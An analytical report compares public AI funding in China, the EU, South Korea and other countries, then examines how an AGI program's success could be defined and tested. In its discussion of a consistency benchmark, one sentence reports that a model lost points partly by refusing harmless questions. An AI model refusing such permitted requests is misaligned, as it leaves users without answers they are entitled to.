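In 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that Chinese spending on AI systems would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, but commentators soon repeated the estimate as if it were for government research spending. Acharya and Arnold (2019) tested the claim in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

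One estimate of the Chinese government's spending on AI research starts from the Finance Ministry's accounts for 2018 and uses programs that published enough detail to show what share went to AI. For basic research, it uses grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search found 1,268 AI grants worth 3.1% of the money, and the foundation's own categories gave between 1.2% and 3.2%, depending on whether automation counted as AI. For applied research and development, it uses 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 projects. AI projects would receive 3% of the funds under a strict definition and 13% under a generous one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. The estimate reduces the 13% to 10% because so much of that money would go to hardware.

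Applying these shares to the whole civilian R&D budget gave $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. The military estimate is closer to guesswork. The ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained, and Acharya and Arnold assumed that up to all of it was military, that 60% of that was R&D, and that 1% to 10% of the R&D was for AI. The combined total was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in the exact range but were fairly sure that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

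Another early study, by the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center that advises the US government, arrived at just $138 million. It counted only spending that it could identify and compare with American programs, and left out projects mainly on related subjects such as robotics. Both estimates can be right, because the institute's is a minimum and CSET's is extrapolated from a sample.

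A later CSET study examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts. According to the South China Morning Post, it found that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more. Such contracts are mostly for purchases, so the finding doesn't show how much military research China does. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian laboratories may do some of that research.

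These studies are old, and no public estimate of the same scope seems to have replaced CSET's. Since 2018, China's total R&D spending has grown a great deal, and language models have become a national priority there.

### State funds that buy shares

The largest Chinese sums in Western headlines usually come from guidance funds, in which a central or local government puts up some capital and invites companies, banks and private investors to add more. The fund then buys shares in businesses, which gives the state a stake in them. These sums are investments rather than research funding, and a company may spend the money on a laboratory, a factory, a sales team or an office park.

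Acharya and Arnold estimated how much Chinese guidance funds invested in AI in 2018. They identified 48 funds that might invest in AI, with targets totaling $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, which left $209 billion. Even a fast fund invested only about a fifth of its capital in a year, which left roughly $40 billion. Most of the 48 funds covered many technologies, so AI companies probably received between $2 billion and $8 billion that year, some of it from private co-investors. Acharya and Arnold considered even that estimate generous.

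China set up a national AI industry fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) of registered capital, which its shareholders have committed to pay in over time. If the fund invested a fifth of that each year, it would put about $1.7 billion a year into companies. China's third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, is much larger at 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), but it supports the whole semiconductor industry. It also backs the AI fund, so adding the two together would count some money twice.

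In March 2025, Chinese officials also announced a national venture fund that they hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year. The money would come from many sources and be spread over AI, quantum technology and other fields.

### Computing subsidies and the data center grid

Chinese cities subsidize computing for AI companies, often with vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. Some provinces also sell cheaper electricity to data centers that use Chinese chips. Recipients may use the subsidized computing for research or to run a chatbot for customers. There is no reliable national total for these subsidies.

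The largest sums are for construction. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, leads the work (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites as a single grid by 2028, and Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology. The money would come largely from government debt, including very long-term special bonds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

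Bloomberg's figure came from unnamed people familiar with a draft. The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* noted that discussions were at an early stage and details could change. Then, on July 31, a spokesperson for the planning agency gave an official figure twice as large, saying that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). But the spokesperson also said that computing relies mainly on investment by companies. Companies will probably pay for most of the computing part of the wider infrastructure program, which includes the grid, according to the Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026).

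The two accounts may be compatible. The 2 trillion yuan could be the state-led portion of the 4 trillion, and "enterprises" includes the state-controlled China Mobile and China Telecom. The 4 trillion yuan is a forecast of total investment from all sources. Neither figure is an appropriation, and neither is for research.

China's draft plan would average $59 billion a year, and the official forecast $118 billion. A handful of American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI construction in 2026 alone, about six times even the larger Chinese figure, which includes private investment. China builds more cheaply, which narrows the gap more for concrete and power lines than for chips.

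Money may not be the main limit on the grid. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, the chipmaker most Chinese AI companies depend on, was already using more than 93% of its most advanced production capacity, and that high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, was scarce. SMIC's co-chief executive has warned that China could end up with idle data centers.

| Channel | What the money pays for | Status | Amount and how anyone knows |
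|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and programs | Research | Spent | $2.0–8.4 billion in 2018, extrapolated from samples |
| Guidance funds | Shares in companies | Partly raised, then invested over years | $2–8 billion into AI in 2018, worked down from announced targets |
| National AI fund | Shares in companies | Committed | 60 billion yuan of registered capital |
| Third chip fund | Shares in chip companies | Committed | 344 billion yuan of registered capital |
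| Computing vouchers | Use of computers | Announced by cities | 600 million yuan in Shanghai, with no national total |
| National data center grid | Construction | Draft | 2 trillion yuan over five years, from unnamed sources |
| All computing networks | Construction | Forecast | 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030, from the planning agency, mostly enterprise money |

The sum of the last column would be large but have no clear meaning, because it would combine one year of research spending with five years of construction spending, and public money with private.

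### The $471 billion and $119 billion figures

Private investment in AI companies from 2013 to 2024 totaled $470.9 billion in the United States and $119.3 billion in China, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index. Some articles and websites mistakenly report these totals, rounded to $471 billion and $119 billion, as government spending on AI.

The federal government can't have spent $471 billion on AI in a year, because it obligated $194 billion for R&D across all fields in fiscal 2024, half of it through the Defense Department. Even spread over 12 years, $471 billion would be $39 billion a year, about nine times what agencies now report for AI.

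The error also makes it seem that the US government spends four times as much on AI as the Chinese government. The figures leave out public research grants in both countries and show only that American AI companies have had much more private capital to draw on.

### Whether Beijing is funding AGI

The strongest evidence for state-backed AGI work in China is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose declared purpose is to develop AGI. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government, under Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023, Zhu urged China's leaders to treat general AI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the state program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The USCC made a similar proposal to Congress a year later. In April 2023, the Politburo, the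 Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, a term that Luong has noted is ambiguous.

Some public money in China does go to AGI research, but the amount seems modest, and Zhu's institute is a strange candidate for a crash program. Zhu is skeptical of giant language models, and his team works on agents that learn from little data in simulated worlds. The institute is not attempting the kind of enormous training run that American advocates of a national project worry about.

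The Chinese organizations that resemble American AGI companies are mostly private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and he funded its early work through his hedge fund. Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. The state supports such companies with tax breaks, subsidies and grants, but most American AI companies are state-supported in a similar sense, since they claim tax credits for research and sell to the Pentagon.

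Official targets and infrastructure plans fit a policy of wide use much better than a policy of pursuing AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people and firms use AI, not how intelligent it is. The Straits Times reports that officials expect the computing network to support factory automation, self-driving cars and robots. The science minister's highlights for 2025 included humanoid robots. This agrees with Luong and Chan's judgments that AGI in the American sense does not drive Chinese policy.

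The design of the grid offers another clue. In June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so if officials measure it at the precision common in training, this is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Working together at 40% of their top speed, these chips could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in under a week:

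5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.185 × 10²¹ × 0.4) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁵ seconds, or 6.6 days.

China therefore has enough chips for a very large training run. But they belong to many owners and sit in data centers across the country, and the planners want to send each job wherever there is spare capacity. That works well for thousands of separate users, and the national computing platform already has more than 10,000 enterprise customers. It works badly for one giant run because the chips must constantly exchange results. A government in a hurry to build AGI would more likely gather its best chips in a few places and give them to one or two teams.

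The public evidence so far shows that the Chinese government funds a little AGI research, tolerates and subsidizes companies that want to build AGI, and puts most of its effort into promoting the use of AI. It could still have a secret AGI program or change course. Chips and power lines meant for factories could later serve an AGI project, and the leadership controls the telecom carriers, so it could quickly reassign their data centers. Signs of such a program or change would include a very large cluster reserved for a single developer, officials merging rival laboratories, or Chinese companies losing access to chips they had already ordered.

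### Public AI research money in the two countries

For fiscal 2024, US agencies reported $3.9 billion of AI research, about 2% of all federal R&D. The best that one can do for China is to take the estimated 645 billion yuan of government-funded R&D in 2024 and try different AI shares:

| AI share of Chinese government R&D | At the market rate | At PPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the same as in the US count | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
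| 3% to 10%, CSET's range for most civilian R&D in 2018 | $2.7–9.1 billion | $5.5–18 billion |
| 6% to 20%, if that share has doubled since | $5.4–18 billion | $11–37 billion |

The results range from half the American figure to more than nine times as much. Much of that spread comes from the AI share, which no one appears to have measured across the Chinese budget since 2018. The share has probably risen, which makes the lower rows more likely. However, CSET's upper bound includes robotics projects that NITRD would count only in part, and the American 2% is too low because it leaves out classified research and much of the Pentagon's development work.

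After adjusting for lower salaries in China, the Chinese government probably spends at least as much as the US government on AI research, and it may spend several times as much. The claim that it spends tens of billions of dollars was highly unlikely to be true in 2019. It could be true now, but it is unproven. Repeating CSET's analysis on recent funding calls could narrow the range considerably, if China still publishes them in enough detail.

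## Comparing the United States with Europe and other countries

The European Union (EU) publishes far more about its AI funding than China does, but most of its best-known figures are sums it hopes others will spend. Its research grants total about €1.6 billion a year. The €30 billion plan that EU leaders discussed in November 2026 is for data centers, and only about €1 billion of EU money for it is committed. Other governments' announcements also need to be checked for how much is committed public money and how much is spending they hope for from others.

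### EU research grants

Most EU research money passes through Horizon Europe, a €93.5 billion program for 2021 to 2027 that awards grants by competition. It put €6.4 billion into AI from 2021 to 2024, or about €1.6 billion a year, and a little over €1.6 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). Funding therefore barely grew while AI became a political priority. The Commission, the EU's executive, wants to double the yearly amount by 2028, but that would depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states have not agreed on.

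About €0.7 billion of the 2025 money is for using AI in other sciences. One earlier project used AI to classify seismic signals, and another monitors biodiversity on farmland. The Commission has committed just €70 million, partly from another program, to large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) meant to extend what current AI can do.

The grants are also too slow and inflexible for a crash program. Money from the 2026–27 calls might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, complained in the article that projects still running in 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT came out and had little freedom to change them.

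National governments fund AI research as well, so the Horizon Europe figure is only part of Europe's public spending.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, which promised to "mobilise" €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories (Stanciuc 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). In EU usage, mobilizing money means bringing it together from every source, including companies that have not yet decided to invest. A gigafactory is a data center with roughly 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips, about four times as many as the EU's current "AI factories". There are 19 AI factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to slides from the EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers.

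The first plan was for up to five gigafactories. Interest seemed strong, and the European Commission's *AI gigafactories* page lists 77 informal proposals for 60 sites. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the plan had grown to seven sites and about €30 billion by the time EU leaders met in Dublin on November 13, 2026, for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also told them she estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion, which has not been budgeted, for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

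The call for tenders shows how much of the €30 billion could come from the EU and its member states. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the EU can give each of four smaller projects up to €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and each of three larger projects twice as much. The EU would therefore spend at most 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion on the first phase and €4 billion on the second. Member states are to match both amounts.

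| Source | Most it would pay | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Firm |
| Member states, first phase | €1 billion | Expected, with some national budgets unfinished |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the next long-term budget |
| Member states, second phase | €4 billion | Expected to match the EU |
| Companies and investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

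As in the first row, Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the only firm EU commitment at about €1 billion. That probably includes up to €600 million that Horizon Europe, the EU's existing research programme, is to invest in gigafactory access for scientists and startups. Adding the gigafactory money to the research budget may therefore count some of it twice.

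The EU and member states will buy computing time in advance rather than give a grant or take a stake in the company. This guarantees the builder a customer and makes it easier to borrow, according to the EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Lockwood quotes the Commission's proposal for the underlying law, which capped the EU's share at 17% of the capital cost or an equivalent purchase of time. That is about €5 billion out of €30 billion. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, has said it will look into adding loans, according to DevelopmentAid's *EIB and European Commission team up to finance AI gigafactories*.

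Investors have been less eager than the 77 informal proposals suggested. In October 2026 the EU moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On November 5 it gave the four smaller projects until February 4, 2027. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the second delay to member states that had not finished their budget procedures. When the leaders discussed the seven gigafactories in Dublin, nobody had won a contract to build one. The lack of bids weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of failure, since bidders often wait until the last day, but a guarantee that depends mostly on an unapproved budget gives lenders little security.

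If the larger sites are built, one with 100,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. However, the first phase requires only about half as many chips, and the sites have up to 18 months after signing to open, which means the second half of 2028. Like the Chinese grid, they are also supposed to serve many users, in this case startups, small firms, universities and public authorities, and a single long training run would push most of them out.

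The EU is short of AI computing capacity. The European Commission puts the EU's share of the world total at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

### A "CERN for AI"

The member governments of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pay for it roughly in proportion to national income, and their scientists share accelerators that no single member would have built. European AI researchers have called for a similar laboratory for AI since at least 2018. The most ambitious proposal came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which estimated in 2024 that a central laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years.

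Von der Leyen promised a European "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term. In November 2025, the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) also compares to CERN. RAISE is a virtual institute that will link existing laboratories through research networks, train doctoral students, and give scientists access to data and to computers that the EU funds elsewhere. The pilot has €108 million, about one three-hundredth of the think tank's estimate, and includes grants for laboratory automation and for models in fields such as materials science.

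Spreading the money out avoids a fight over which country gets the laboratory and lets scientists stay where they are. But the comparison with CERN mostly fails, because CERN's members share a machine, while RAISE has none of its own and would have to rely on the gigafactories. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who co-writes an annual report on AI, told Science|Business that he had sat through three sessions on RAISE and still did not know concretely what it was. University leaders were more positive about the idea but also wanted much more money.

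At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and recruiting an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Commission wants to expand it from 2028, alongside a "moonshot" on next-generation AI. Liviu Stirbat, a Commission official, said the moonshot would look beyond large language models, and that Europe should prepare to lead the next stage instead of chasing the present one. This approach costs less than building a giant cluster, but it will succeed only if the next advance comes from a method other than large language models.

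### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea has gone further than the EU in funding the models themselves. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage, to build foundation models, the large general models that other applications run on. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The state supplies chips, data and help with hiring, worth about 530 billion won ($370 million) according to press reports at the time.

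The ministry planned to review the teams every six months and drop the weakest until about two remained, similar to how DARPA runs its programs. In the first review, in January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver is the country's largest internet company, and its models had scored well, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent because it relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

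That decision shows that South Korea wanted a model that no foreign company could withdraw. A government that wanted only the most capable model would have kept Naver, and might not have minded where one component came from. The 95% target also suggests that having the most capable model was not the priority, since a team can meet it by staying slightly behind the leaders, which is much cheaper than overtaking them. The contest also splits a modest supply of chips among several teams, which is a sensible way to find out which teams are good but makes it harder to attempt the largest possible training run.

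The contest is a small part of South Korea's AI budget. For 2026 the government proposed 10.1 trillion won, three times the previous year's 3.3 trillion. Of this, 7.5 trillion was for infrastructure and training people, and 2.6 trillion was for bringing AI into industry, public services and daily life. A separate National Growth Fund is to provide 150 trillion won in loans and equity over five years, with about 30 trillion for AI. Half of the fund's money is to come from private sources.

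### Other governments' main programs

**Japan** promised in November 2024 to provide more than 10 trillion yen in subsidies and financial support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Most of the early money went to chip factories. A better measure of AI spending is the 387 billion yen in the economy ministry's fiscal 2026 budget plan for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. The ministry's GENIAC program also pays part of Japanese model developers' computing bills.

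**The United Kingdom** set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan in the June 2025 spending review, which covers roughly four years. Much of the money is for public computing, and up to £500 million is for a Sovereign AI Unit that can invest in British companies.

Germany's research ministry said in 2023 that it would put more than €1.6 billion into AI during the parliamentary term that began in 2021, largely as grants. France has committed about €2.5 billion to AI from its France 2030 investment plan. The €109 billion that President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2025 consists of pledges from companies and foreign investors. Both countries have signed the joint agreement to buy computing time at the gigafactories.

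Canada's 2024 budget provided C$2 billion over five years for computing, split between public supercomputers, support for private data centers and help with companies' computing bills. The 2025 budget announced C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money already set aside.

**India** approved in March 2024 a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Nearly half of the money is for computing, which the government rents from private providers and offers to researchers and startups at a discount.

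**Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates** fund AI mainly by taking equity in companies. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company founded in May 2025. Abu Dhabi's state-backed MGX invests in AI firms and data centers at home and abroad, and a government research institute there develops the Falcon models. In both countries, public funding, state-owned business and foreign partners' money are hard to separate.

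### Public money per person and as a share of GDP

These sums can be compared in dollars, per person and as a share of GDP. For example, Horizon Europe's €1.6 billion is $1.8 billion at the 2025 average of about $1.13 per euro. That is $4.00 for each of the EU's 450 million people, or 0.009% of the EU's GDP of about €18.5 trillion.

The table uses the same method for Europe and other countries, with rounded exchange rates, populations and GDP for 2025. It spreads multiyear sums evenly over their periods. Governments often revise such plans, so each row shows the plan as announced or proposed. A dash means the sum, the period or the public share is too unclear to give a number.

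| Government | Public money counted | Kind | Per year | Per person | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reported AI research, fiscal 2025 | Grants, contracts, government laboratories | $4.2 billion | $12 | 0.014% |
| EU | Horizon Europe AI funding, 2025 | Grants | $1.8 billion | $4 | 0.009% |
| EU and member states | Gigafactories, up to €10 billion | Advance purchase of computing | – | – | – |
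| South Korea | Proposed AI budget, 2026 | Grants, public computing, support for adoption | $7.1 billion | $137 | 0.4% |
| Japan | Economy ministry's AI plan, fiscal 2026 | Mostly subsidies | $2.6 billion | $21 | 0.06% |
| United Kingdom | AI action plan, about four years | Public computing, grants, equity | $0.7 billion | $10 | 0.02% |
| Germany | Research ministry's AI funding, 2021–2025 | Mostly grants | $0.5 billion | $5 | 0.009% |
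| France | France 2030 money for AI | Grants and investments | – | – | – |
| Canada | Computing strategy, five years | Public computing, subsidies | $0.3 billion | $7 | 0.013% |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, five years | Mostly subsidized computing | $0.2 billion | $0.16 | 0.006% |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Equity | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | MGX and research institutes | Equity, grants | – | – | – |

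The American figure is the narrowest, because it covers only research and leaves out most military AI. South Korea's is among the broadest, but South Korea probably does spend more per person than the United States, since the order would reverse only if research made up less than 9% of the Korean total. Japan's lead per person is less certain. The British and Canadian figures are close enough to the American one that a change in definition could reverse the order.

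The EU figure in the table is low partly because it leaves out national budgets. Member states would together have to add about €3.3 billion a year in AI research funding to reach the American level of $12 per person. Germany's program provides roughly an eighth of that.

The United States leads in annual research funding reported by a single government under a common definition. Its much larger advantage, in computing and frontier models, comes from private companies and does not appear in the table.

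### Why no official series exists

Governments report their research budgets to the OECD by purpose, such as health, energy or defense. AI serves all of these purposes and has no category of its own. The OECD has tried two ways to work around this problem.

One way to compare countries' AI funding is to read the grant descriptions. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita et al., 2021) searched the project descriptions of 13 funding streams in eight countries and the European Commission. It started with two existing lists of AI terms, used a language model to find words that appear in similar contexts in AI journals and grant databases, and then removed terms that were too vague. It counted a project as AI if the abstract had one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain.

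The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* estimates that funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of the growth came from adding databases to the count later. Funding in the streams with consistent records rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, provided more than three-quarters of the money counted over the whole period, though the EU's programs had recently become the largest single source.

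One practical advantage of the method is that an agency can run the OECD's code on confidential records and send back only totals. But it counts a medical project that uses an AI tool in a new way along with one that invents a new algorithm. The study also left out Germany, South Korea, and the US Defense and Energy Departments. It was a proof of concept, and later work on the same database has gone in other directions. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, used the database to classify research by the social goals it serves.

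The second way starts from national totals for items such as R&D, software and the pay of computer specialists. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) multiplied each total by an AI share estimated from patents, university courses and workforce data. They estimated AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, of which 27% was public. AI R&D was 13% of the total, or about €33 billion, compared with about €90 billion in the United States.

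These figures include private spending, and the 27% covers everything from training courses to telecom equipment, so it cannot be used to calculate public spending on AI research. The estimates also depend heavily on definitions. An earlier EU estimate for 2020, which the same paper cites, was at most €16 billion.

Even specialists can confuse the potential value of contracts with research spending. Fonteneau and colleagues write that Brookings found a $4.6 billion rise in US spending on AI R&D within a year, but that sum was the potential value of contracts.

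Official data on AI will improve, but they still will not show how much research each government funds, which this comparison requires. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new rules for national accounts that list AI systems as a separate kind of software. The first national estimates under these rules are due by 2029 or 2030 and will value AI as an asset, regardless of who paid for it.

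### Whether these governments aim at AGI

The stated goals of the programs in the table are computing capacity, domestic models, wider use of AI or less dependence on foreign companies. None of them names AGI as its goal. South Korea came closest in early 2025, when its science ministry announced plans for a research program of about 1 trillion won ($700 million) on core technologies for AGI. That funding, spread over several years, would be larger than the model contest's but far smaller than the country's spending on infrastructure and adoption.

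Governments can lack an AGI goal even when their leaders think AGI may be near. Von der Leyen said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, yet the program her Commission launched in November 2025 was a €108 million pilot for scientists. Governments may doubt that they could win a race to AGI, or expect to buy it from a company. Some may also be unsure what they would be promising, since there are no agreed boundaries between "frontier AI", "next-generation AI" and AGI.

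## Deciding what would count as delivering AGI

The Manhattan Project showed that its bomb worked by detonating one in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. AGI has no equivalent test. The USCC's definition covers "all cognitive domains" but doesn't list them or say how to test for them, so a program that used this definition could not prove that it had finished.

Outsiders must be able to check the result because the people running a program have a stake in it. A contractor gains by declaring success early if it earns a bonus for delivery, and by never finishing if it is paid by the year. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem, because Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed,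 according to a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026). Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in which AGI no longer triggers anything. Two companies with large sums at stake preferred to drop their test for AGI, so a government should not expect to write a good one easily.

### Four definitions and the proof each would need

The most common definition of AGI is **human-level performance on all cognitive tasks**. Levin and Maas (2020) describe systems "at least at human level in every cognitive domain" in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on when a crash program for AGI might succeed. Tests can never prove that a system meets this definition, because there is always another task to try, although one clear failure would prove that it doesn't. The definition also leaves open which tasks and which people it refers to, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023)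 pointed out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to answer both questions. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate the share of people the system beats in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in it. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny. The test is still only a plan, because good tasks are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

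**Economic usefulness** is the standard in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The best proof would be results from real workplaces. But laws, customs and ethical objections can keep a capable system out of a job, so Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should require the ability to do the work, not actual use. A funder testing for that ability would have to choose a sample of jobs and decide how to weight them. The charter does not specify whether physical work counts, though much paid work is physical.

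Morris and colleagues themselves propose **graded levels**, which rank general systems against adults who have the relevant skill, on most cognitive tasks that don't require a body. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The second half of the USCC's definition, about surpassing the sharpest human minds, belongs at the "Superhuman" level.

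Defining AGI in levels would let a government pay in stages. However, Morris and colleagues deliberately did not choose the test tasks or set the share a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring AI systems on ten human abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The abilities, which include mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

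An average can hide a gap like that. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would do poorly on any project longer than a day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this objection and shows how the score changes with the method of averaging. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's 57% would become zero, so a funder would have to choose the formula before seeing any results.

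The tests might also measure something different in a machine than in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standard procedures make a test repeatable but do not establish that it is valid for AI systems. For example, remembering a long list of digits is much weaker evidence of working memory in a computer than in a person.

### Peak ability and dependable ability

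The best AI systems are now far better at mathematics than ordinary people. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. The benchmark's owner declared the tier saturated. Models have also solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which a model solved in November 2026.

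That same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested leading models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four human raters answered the original correctly.

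The best five of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

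The single-try score is closer to peak ability, meaning the best a system can do, while the 16-try score measures dependable ability, meaning what it does every time. Peak ability is often enough in mathematics. If a model fails 99 times and then finds a valid proof, a computer can check the proof, and the earlier failures don't matter. But when a system files tax returns or controls a power grid, each failure does harm and may be hard to detect. Some definitions of AGI explicitly include dependability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

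The study does not show that people are more dependable than the models. The human raters, working without calculators, got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, below the best models' score. Nobody asked them to repeat the test or answer the variants. If errors were random, a person who is right 91% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. Human errors are probably less random than that, but no one has measured this.

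Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The pattern of errors is more informative. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models miscounted objects or misjudged positions and directions, yet people found the visual questions easiest. Giving the models more time to reason helped much more with text than with pictures. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 on visual ones.

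### Who says that AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

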